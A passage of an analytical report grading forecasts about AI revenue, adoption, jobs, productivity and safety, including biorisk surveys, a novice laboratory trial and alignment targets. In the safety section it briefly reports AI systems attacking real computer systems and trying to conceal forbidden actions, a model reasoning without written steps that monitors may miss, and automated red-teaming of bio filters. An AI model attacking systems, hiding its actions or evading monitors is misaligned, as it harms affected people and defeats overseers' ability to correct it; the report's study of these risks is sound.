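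Annualized revenue has grown since then, though unevenly. Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Three months later it was $81 billion, according to the company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two companies' latest figures total $131 billion, 46% above the superforecasters' figure.

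A run rate based on one unusually good month can overstate a year's revenue, but the companies' quarterly revenue supports these numbers. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*) and OpenAI had $10 billion (The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Together, that is a rate of $107 billion a year. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Applying the same accounting rule to both companies would change the total, but it would have to cut Anthropic's figure in half for the superforecasters' forecast to be correct.

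Forecasters had good reason to expect slower growth, since technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and by August 2026 it was growing at a rate of 7.5-fold a year. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became useful enough in late 2025 to create a burst of new demand. ChatGPT had created an earlier burst, in which OpenAI's revenue rose from $28 million in 2022 to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. OpenAI's growth then slowed, and its revenue tripled in 2024.

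If revenue grows in bursts, a forecast made during one can easily be too high. Combined revenue rose by about a quarter between August and November 2026, a rate of 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's revenue in its latest quarter was running nearly 20% below its internal projections, though these may be partly targets. Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, but suspected in October that this was too optimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to increase their revenue by more than 70% in a few weeks to reach that figure by themselves.

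*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply. Yet the company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. That is 11 times its annualised revenue, so Anthropic is relying on its own forecast of future revenue.

### Use at work

LEAP's forecast of 4% is for the share of all US work hours in which people use generative AI. This share is estimated from a national survey in which workers report their own use, and if the researchers publish a range, the question uses the midpoint. The measure is stricter than the share of people who have tried AI, because someone who uses it for one hour a week adds only that hour.

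Working from a misleading baseline, the panel under-forecast the level of AI use, which reached 5.7%, but over-forecast its growth. Murphy and colleagues explain that participants saw a 2% baseline for 2024, taken from an early version of the research, so their forecast implied that AI use would double in a little over a year. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for 2024, and from its midpoint of 4.1%, AI use grew only 1.4-fold. If participants had seen 4.1% and still expected a doubling, they would have forecast about 8%, which is too high.

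Different measures of adoption give very different impressions. The table combines figures from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the same economists' *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| US measure | Late 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI | 45% | 54.6% (2025) |
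| Workers who used it for work in the past week | about 28% | 39.2% (spring 2026) |
| Work hours assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% (spring 2026) |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% (spring 2026) |

Someone who correctly predicted in 2024 that most adults would soon use AI would have been very wrong to conclude from this that AI would soon assist with most work. Short-term data could also mislead forecasters. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* found that the share of workers using AI was fairly stable between August and November 2024, but the share then rose by about 11 percentage points in a year and a half.

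The spread of older technologies was a better guide to how quickly people would adopt generative AI. Bick and colleagues found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer did after its first mass-market model. When they included use at home, it had spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet.

Adoption by firms is harder to compare with forecasts because it has no obvious definition. A firm may count as an adopter if one department is running a trial, while one where half the staff use chatbots on their own accounts may not. Vistage, a business advisory network, reports that firms lag behind their workers in using AI, and that many adopters use it only for marketing or trial projects in data analysis. A forecast that half of firms will use AI could therefore be right or wrong depending on the survey.

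### Jobs

The best-known forecast about automation and jobs dates from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on the skills each requires, and counted those above 70% as high risk.

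The 47% is Frey and Osborne's estimate of the share of jobs that machines might be able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, though people often repeat the figure as a forecast of job losses. As a forecast of losses it would be far too high, since the United States has many more jobs now than in 2013. An occupation can be exposed to automation and still grow, as radiology has. The estimate itself can't be checked, because it has no firm date and no test of what counts as automatable.

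Their ranking of occupations is easier to check, and at least part of it looks wrong. They gave accountants a 94% chance of being automatable and software application developers only about 4%, but programming has since become one of the main uses of AI.

Newer forecasts of job losses are hard to grade because researchers disagree about what has happened so far. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. One American study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. A third study found that employment in exposed sectors had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but that wages in those sectors had not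 fallen.

Any effect on the labour market as a whole has been small so far. Another study in the same review found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI had not yet had a large effect on employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

### Productivity and growth

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ greatly. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% at the lowest of these rates and 14% at the highest.

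Some of the disagreement is about how long the gains will last. In a 2025 analysis covered by Fortune (2025), Federal Reserve economists expected AI to make a "noteworthy contribution" to the level of productivity but thought the boost to growth might be temporary. Electric light had that effect. It stopped adding to productivity growth once every workplace had it, though productivity stayed higher.

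The survey of workers gives a rough check on these forecasts. The share of work hours saved rose by 0.6 percentage points in less than two years. If workers turned all of that time into extra output, productivity growth would be about 0.3 points a year higher, which is well above Acemoglu's figure and below Aghion and Bunel's range. But workers may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on something other than work. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* notes that the survey could also miss gains, because it doesn't cover tasks that firms have fully automated.

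A comparison of industries gives a larger but less convincing estimate. According to Vistage, the St. Louis Fed found that industries where AI saved one percentage point more of working time had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their earlier trend. Saving 1% of working time should raise output per hour by only about 1%, so most of the difference probably has another cause. For example, industries that were already improving quickly may have adopted AI sooner. The correlation was also weak, at 0.32.

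Investment in AI also adds to GDP, even if the AI makes no one more productive. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that AI-related categories made up 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025. Other spending would probably have been higher without the boom, so Furman credited AI with only about half of GDP growth in that period. Half of six months' growth is small compared with total GDP, and by October 2026 Todd saw no large effect on GDP. Most forecasters had expected this, although large economy-wide changes within three or four years are rare for any technology.

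Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected longer-range forecasts from 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each participant gave an overall forecast of GDP growth and one for each of three scenarios, in which AI progress is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

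| Group | Growth per year, 2025–2029 | The same, if progress is rapid | Growth per year, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These forecasts are above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. If growth turns out to be about 2.0%, the economists will have over-forecast it. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

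In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists and AI experts gave nearly the same chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 (61% and 62%). Most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different views of how very capable AI would affect an economy. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, so other economists may think differently.

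### Why revenue grew faster than output

An AI company's revenue rises as soon as a customer starts paying, but the customer's output rises only if its staff save time on work that matters and the firm finds a use for that time. Suppose a programmer writes code twice as fast but each change still waits a week for review. The firm pays for the tool from the first day, but its product improves hardly any faster until someone reorganises the reviews, which may mean changing the jobs of people who never use the tool.

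AI revenue can also grow enormously and still be small compared with the economy. You and Bye note that $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world economy. The increase from $30 billion to $100 billion was extraordinary for the companies, but it was less than 0.1% of world spending. Even if customers gained several dollars for every dollar they spent, the effect would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in economic growth.

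Revenue can also grow without many more people using AI. In roughly the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled their revenue, while the share of US work hours assisted by AI rose only from 5.7% to 6.3%. The comparison is loose because the revenue is worldwide and the work hours cover only the US. But it is consistent with a small number of customers spending much more, especially on coding agents, which can run unattended for hours.

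Forecasters will therefore tend to underestimate future AI revenue if they base it on AI's effect on output, and to overestimate the effect on output if they base it on revenue. Forecasts of output based on revenue could later prove too low if firms reorganise their work and several years of delayed gains arrive together.

### Public concern

The AI Digest respondents also forecast what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4% in 2024, and the median respondent expected it to reach 2% by the end of 2025. The actual share was 0.625%. The forecast was only 1.4 percentage points too high, but it was 3.2 times the actual share.

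Rounding probably contributed to the error. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents chose a low round number such as 1% or 2%, and even 1% was too high. Some respondents forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract attention. Their forecasts of public concern were too high partly because they expected AI to affect the economy more than it did.

Many Americans could be worried about AI despite this outcome, because someone who is very worried about AI but even more worried about prices would name prices. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.625% is only about six people, so small changes in this measure mean little.

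### Forecasts that are too early to grade

| Forecast | Forecaster | Due |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists 8% of US work hours | LEAP experts | End of 2027 |
| AI assists 18% of US work hours | LEAP experts | End of 2030 |
| 15% of US adults use AI for companionship every day | LEAP experts | End of 2030 |
| US GDP grows by 2.5% a year | Economists and AI experts | 2025–2029 |
| AI may raise unemployment to 10–20% | Dario Amodei, 2025 | About 2030 |
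| Three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | LEAP experts, 50% chance | End of 2032 |
| About 7% of new hires at top technology firms are entry-level | LEAP experts | Through 2040 |

The forecasts for work hours come from *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that quotes the panel's results. The share of hours assisted by AI has been rising by about 1.3 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach about 8% at the end of 2027, matching the forecast, but only 12% at the end of 2030. If it grew at a constant percentage rate instead, it would reach about 9% at the end of 2027 and 20% at the end of 2030. The 2027 result may therefore be of little use in judging whether the 2030 forecast is too high.

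LEAP has also asked how much white-collar employment will change by the start of 2028 and 2031, as measured by six occupations, including lawyers, architects and human resources specialists. Software developers hold more than a third of the jobs in these six occupations, so the result could depend mostly on them. White-collar employment as a whole could fall while employment in the six grows, or the reverse.

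The forecasts that assume rapid AI progress can be graded only if AI in 2030 fits that scenario, and the average economist gave this a 14% chance.

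## Safety: robustness, biological misuse and alignment research

Some AI forecasts concern the harm that AI could do, or ways of preventing it. If forecasters underestimate a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a virus, the world is riskier than they thought, but if they underestimate progress in protective research, such as work on making classifiers harder to fool, it is safer.

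| Quantity | Bears on | Forecast or target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, June 2022 | Protection | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| A model matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | Danger | After 2030 | April 2025 |
| OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk level to "high" in 2025 | Danger | 30% chance | It did |
| Novices with AI who complete three core laboratory tasks, mid-2025 | Danger | 27% | 5.2% |
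| Core problems of superintelligence alignment solved | Protection | Target: July 2027 | Team disbanded in 2024 |
| Interpretability detects most model problems | Protection | Target: 2027 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic's own search for ways past its safeguards matches outside testers | Protection | Target: January 2027 | October 2026 |

Some of these capabilities could also do good. For example, a model that can troubleshoot virology experiments is useful to people developing vaccines. The table counts a capability as dangerous if researchers asked about it because of the risk.

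### Accuracy under attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make an AI system get it wrong. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice, so that a photograph still looks like a cat but the classifier labels it a truck. Researchers often test defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the usual version of the test, the attacker may alter every colour value in a photograph, but only slightly:

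|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i

Here xᵢ is an original colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, and x′ᵢ is the altered value. The score, called robust accuracy, is the share of photographs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

In each step of a typical attack, the attacker calculates which way to move each colour value to increase the classifier's error, moves them all a little, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automating such tests, uses 100 steps of 2/255. An attack can miss harmful alterations that exist, so a better attack can lower a classifier's score. The public ranking RobustBench therefore combines four attack methods, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

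Hypermind's forecasters expected the best robust accuracy to be 70.4% by 30 June 2022, but it was 66.6%. Robust accuracy was the only one of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest on which progress was slower than the median forecast. The error was small, with the forecast odds of a correct answer 1.2 times the actual odds. On MATH, the forecast odds were only a seventh of the actual odds.

The forecast was also close in time. A 2023 model by Wang and colleagues scored 70.69%, so AI reached the forecast level at most 18 months late. Progress since then looks slow. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Wang's model as still fifth in the ranking and a model by Bartoldson and colleagues as first. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* took from the ranking all date from 2018 to 2024. Making one adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the network, so defences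 that train on such examples take a lot of compute to develop. Researchers may also have lost interest in CIFAR-10, so the age of the leading model does not prove that progress on robustness has stopped.

This benchmark is weak evidence about protective research in general. Resisting tiny changes to photographs is very different from resisting a cleverly worded request to a chatbot. Even among image attacks, *Auto-ART* finds that testing only one kind of alteration can hide serious failures. A robust classifier may also do worse on ordinary photographs, which robust accuracy does not measure. If exactly one of the four Hypermind benchmarks was going to fall short, there was a one in four chance it would be this one.

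### Epidemic risk and the virology test

There are more forecasts about biological misuse, and most of them concern danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026, and for some scenarios with safeguards in place.

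| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about what has gone wrong in complex laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that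 o3 had matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached another listed ability, answering long questions about biological threats.

Respondents clearly under-forecast performance on this test, but the result is weaker evidence of a general bias. If they had given each of the 13 abilities a 10% chance of arriving within a year, they would have expected about one to arrive, and one or two did. The other abilities cannot yet count as over-forecasts because their expected dates have not passed.

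The epidemic estimates are almost impossible to check. A risk of 0.3% a year means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5% means one every 67 years. A year without one in 2028 would fit both estimates almost equally well.

The institute surveyed another group of 77 experts and superforecasters after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the test. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that this group's median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% forecast for a world in which a model had passed, even though the question also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The comparison is loose because the two groups had different members, but people may have worried less about a model that could match virologists once it existed and no disaster had followed.

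### OpenAI's risk ratings

At the start of 2025, OpenAI rated its models as a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI Digest respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise the rating to "high" by the end of the year, and it did.

A model could get the higher rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningful help with a known one. Epoch AI found that many respondents doubted models could develop new kinds of threats. They were probably right, but they underestimated how soon models would give meaningful help to people with basic training, which was enough for the higher rating.

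Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for its rating of models' ability to act autonomously. Both ratings rose. The three probabilities add up to 1.55 expected events, and all three events occurred. Three unrelated events with these probabilities would all happen about 12% of the time, so the evidence of bias is weak.

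The ratings also depend on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI could raise a rating as a precaution before anyone had shown that a model gave dangerous help. It can also drop a category, as it did with persuasion in April 2025, which left the persuasion forecast without an outcome.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested directly whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience carry out tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The team randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the tasks and no human help.

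Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 respondents what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall median forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 people with AI would succeed, but only four did. Forecasters overestimated this dangerous capability by much more than they overestimated the protective capability measured on CIFAR-10.

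Respondents overestimated novices' success by a factor of 1.8 without AI and by a factor of 5.2 with it. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating how hard the tasks were for novices even without AI accounts for a little over a third of the error with AI.

The trial gives much less information about how much AI multiplied the success rate. The virologists' median forecasts imply a 1.3-fold gain, and the overall medians imply a 2.25-fold gain. Hong and colleagues later combined evidence from all the tasks and estimated a 1.32-fold gain on the core tasks, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. Both forecasts fall within that range, so forecasters could have been roughly right about the relative benefit of AI, even though they were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed.

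There were other signs that AI helped. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it, and those with AI finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

One explanation for the low success rate is that laboratory work requires skills that people can learn only by practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice also played a part. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for a DNA assembly task, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Forecasters may therefore have been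 right that AI could help novices this much, but expected it too early.

The trial could also underestimate what a determined person would achieve with the same models. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the trial's organisers, notes that 40% of participants never uploaded images, although doing so might have helped them find mistakes. Four new leading models came out during the trial, so its results were already becoming outdated when it ended.

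After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had over-forecast the first trial, but these new estimates may be too low because they made them before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis.

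### Targets for alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The field's best-known dates are targets rather than forecasts. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The team was to ensure that systems much smarter than people would follow human intent, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said the effort might fail, so missing the target would not show that its researchers had expected to succeed.

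OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders decided to leave. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe* quotes one of them, Jan Leike, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The deadline is seven months away, but success looks very unlikely. OpenAI's definition of a solution requires evidence that convinces machine-learning and safety researchers. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* still described cases in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

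OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it at very large scale. AI can now do part of that job. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes how Anthropic uses an AI system to interpret the concepts found inside a model. That is far less than a human researcher does, so forecasters would have to specify which tasks "automated alignment research" covers.

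### Targets for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model. In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast was slower. He would "bet strongly" that it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). If that happens in 2031, Amodei's forecast will have been right even though Anthropic missed its target.

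The work was at an early stage when Amodei wrote. Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts inside a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion. Since then, the company's interpretability team has largely moved from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change in their team at Google DeepMind. These changes make a complete explanation less likely in the near future, but researchers may be able to detect most problems without one.

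Newer models also make detection more urgent. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor written reasoning may therefore miss more, even if their methods are no worse.

Anthropic reached one narrower protective target nearly three months early. In February 2026, it set out to find ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027, which the company had "moderate confidence" of meeting. It built an automated system and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. This target is closer to a forecast than the others because Anthropic stated its confidence. But the company set and graded the goal itself, and finding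 weaknesses in a filter is easier than removing them all.

### Danger and protection compared

If forecasters tend to expect too little danger and too much protection, their safety forecasts are too reassuring. They underestimated the danger on the virology test, OpenAI's risk rating and the Cybench hacking test, where the AI Digest forecast was 20 points too low. They overestimated it in the laboratory trial, the only one of these to measure what people could do with AI's help. The evidence that danger is under-forecast therefore comes mainly from tests of models and a company's ratings.

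There is almost no evidence that experts over-forecast progress in protective research. The only ordinary forecast, for CIFAR-10, had a small error. The large alignment and interpretability goals were never central estimates, and the red-teaming goal was met early. Protective research may well be progressing too slowly, but it is over-forecast only if experts expected faster progress. Amodei, for example, wrote in 2025 that interpretability was behind the rest of AI, and anyone who expected it to stay behind will be right if it does.

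A fair test would have the same people forecast both the dangers of AI and the protections against them, with full probability distributions and the same deadlines. The following pairs of forecasts would be useful.

| Dangerous capability | Protective progress |
|---|---|
| Share of novices with AI who complete the laboratory tasks in a repeat trial | Share of attempts to get past the best safeguards that fail, for a fixed amount of expert effort |
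| Best score on a new hacking test | Share of newly found serious software flaws that developers fix within a month |
| Best score on problems that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning | Share of deliberately planted faults that interpretability tools find, at a fixed rate of false alarms |
| Year in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | Year in which major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders |

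Someone other than the developers should measure the outcomes. The organisers would also have to set the attack methods or the amount of attacker effort in advance, because a defence can look worse when attackers simply try harder.

Suppose outcomes for dangerous capabilities fell at the 65th percentile of forecasts on average, and outcomes for protective progress at the 35th. An evaluator would need about 15 independent questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. In practice the number would be higher, because the answers would be somewhat correlated.

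## The same forecasters on different kinds of quantity

In two tournaments and two long scenarios outside AI safety, the same people forecast several kinds of quantity at the same time. Enough of the dates they forecast for have passed to compare their errors.

These forecasts are the best available test of whether the kind of quantity matters, because they hold the forecasters and the period fixed. Holding the forecasters fixed matters because different groups make different errors. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than experts had, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

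If the same group answers every question, general caution can't explain why it forecasts some quantities too low and others too high. Outcomes might average the 65th percentile of a cautious group's forecasts on every subject, but caution would not put them at the 65th for benchmarks and the 35th for chips. That difference could come from the kind of quantity, the wording, the choice of questions or how much the group knew about each subject.

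### The Metaculus tournament

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions in the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament had clear answers. The pooled forecasts showed no bias, but the four categories differed.

| Category | Typical question | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Under-forecast |
| Computing | Operations per second per dollar of the best graphics processor | Over-forecast |
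| Publications | Number of papers in a subfield by a given date | Over-forecast |
| Economic indicators | Market value of a technology company | Slightly over-forecast, possibly by chance |

Prieto compared the categories by outcome percentile. On some benchmarks, such as perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), a lower number is better. He reversed those percentiles so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than expected. He calculated a 95% confidence interval for each category's average. The interval for benchmarks lay entirely above those for computing and publications, and overlapped the one for economic indicators by only 2 percentage points.

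He also ran a regression, which can be written as

outcome percentile = a + b₁ × computing + b₂ × publications + b₃ × economic + error

Each category variable equals 1 for questions in that category and 0 for all others. All three variables are 0 for a benchmark question, so a is the average percentile for benchmarks. Each b is the difference between another category's average and the benchmark average. If benchmarks averaged 65 and computing averaged 35, b₁ would be −30. In Prieto's results, all three coefficients were negative. If the categories really had the same average, each coefficient would be that far from zero less than 1% of the time.

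Two categories can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap, as the regression finds for economic indicators and benchmarks. Suppose one category averages 65 and another 47, each with an interval of 10 points either way. The intervals overlap by 2 points, but if both true values were the same number in that overlap, one average would have to be at least 8 points too high and the other at least 8 points too low. If the true values were equal, a gap of 18 points or more would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

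These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Benchmark scores often rise together, and one fall in the stock market can lower the value of several companies, so the evidence is weaker than the 1% figure indicates. However, Prieto had little freedom to choose categories that fitted the outcomes, because the categories follow from what the questions ask. Between 25 and 100 people contributed to each combined forecast, and they were not necessarily the same people each time. But the prize rules discouraged entrants from answering only on topics they liked, so separate groups of forecasters probably did not produce the split.

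A bigger problem is that the over-forecast quantities may not measure AI progress. Some of the computing questions were about the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Prieto notes that scientists mostly use these machines for numerical simulations, and that some of the fastest had no graphics processors, the chips developers use to train most AI. The paper counts often covered only about six months, so they may have depended more on the timing of conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Even if all of Prieto's results are correct, they may not show that the forecasters expected too much of AI hardware or AI research.

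Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards. Economic indicators from those years would not include most of the later growth in AI revenue, which forecasters underestimated.

The errors were also often large. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. For a well-calibrated forecaster, four times as many outcomes should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. The forecasters were therefore too confident as well as too high on these questions. Prieto looked for a common cause behind the biggest misses and found none. He also did not think any of them depended on a result published just before the deadline, as the miss on the MATH forecast for 2022 had.

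The tournament's forecasts were inaccurate by Metaculus standards. The site's logarithmic score gives zero to a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on the site. Forecasts that looked further ahead did not score worse. Leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier series, from late 2019 and early 2020, and averaged 1.77 on its 11 numerical questions. Like the tournament, that series showed no overall bias, but it had too few questions to compare categories.

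### Climate technology and AI in the XPT

XPT participants under-forecast AI benchmark scores but expected climate technology to progress much faster than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for two climate quantities in 2024.

| Quantity | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
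| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters expected hydrogen to cost 40% less than it did, and experts expected it to cost 53% less. Their carbon capture forecasts were much further off, by factors of 32 and 60.

Only the superforecasters allow a comparison of the same people across subjects, because the domain experts on hydrogen were climate specialists and those on MATH were AI specialists. In both fields, though, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. People may choose a field partly because they expect it to advance, or they may hear more about its plans than about its obstacles. In either case, some of the difference in the direction of the errors comes from the fields themselves, because both groups erred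 in one direction on AI and in the other on climate technology.

The two groups were almost equally accurate overall, so their overall scores don't show these differences. Accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so the resolved questions give little reason to trust one side of the debate about those risks more than the other.

Hydrogen and carbon capture are only two quantities, and both depend on companies building large plants. They may only show that forecasters expect too much of new physical infrastructure, not of climate technology in general. However, the XPT's AI questions were not all about software. One was about AI training costs, which the superforecasters underestimated. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the other participants did little better, expecting spending to grow by about 6% to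 20% a year, against Epoch AI's estimate of 34% to 91%. Metaculus forecasters had over-forecast their computing questions, so forecasts about computing can be too high or too low, depending on whether they concern supercomputers, chips or budgets.

The institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one that assumes a quantity's current trend will continue and one that assumes the quantity won't change. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

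The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where even the participants expected too little change. Expecting progress helped the participants on the benchmarks, but they may have lost that advantage on questions like carbon capture.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

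*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might advance from 2025 onward and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, by the end of 2027. It includes figures for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and much else, so we can also compare its forecasts for different kinds of quantity.

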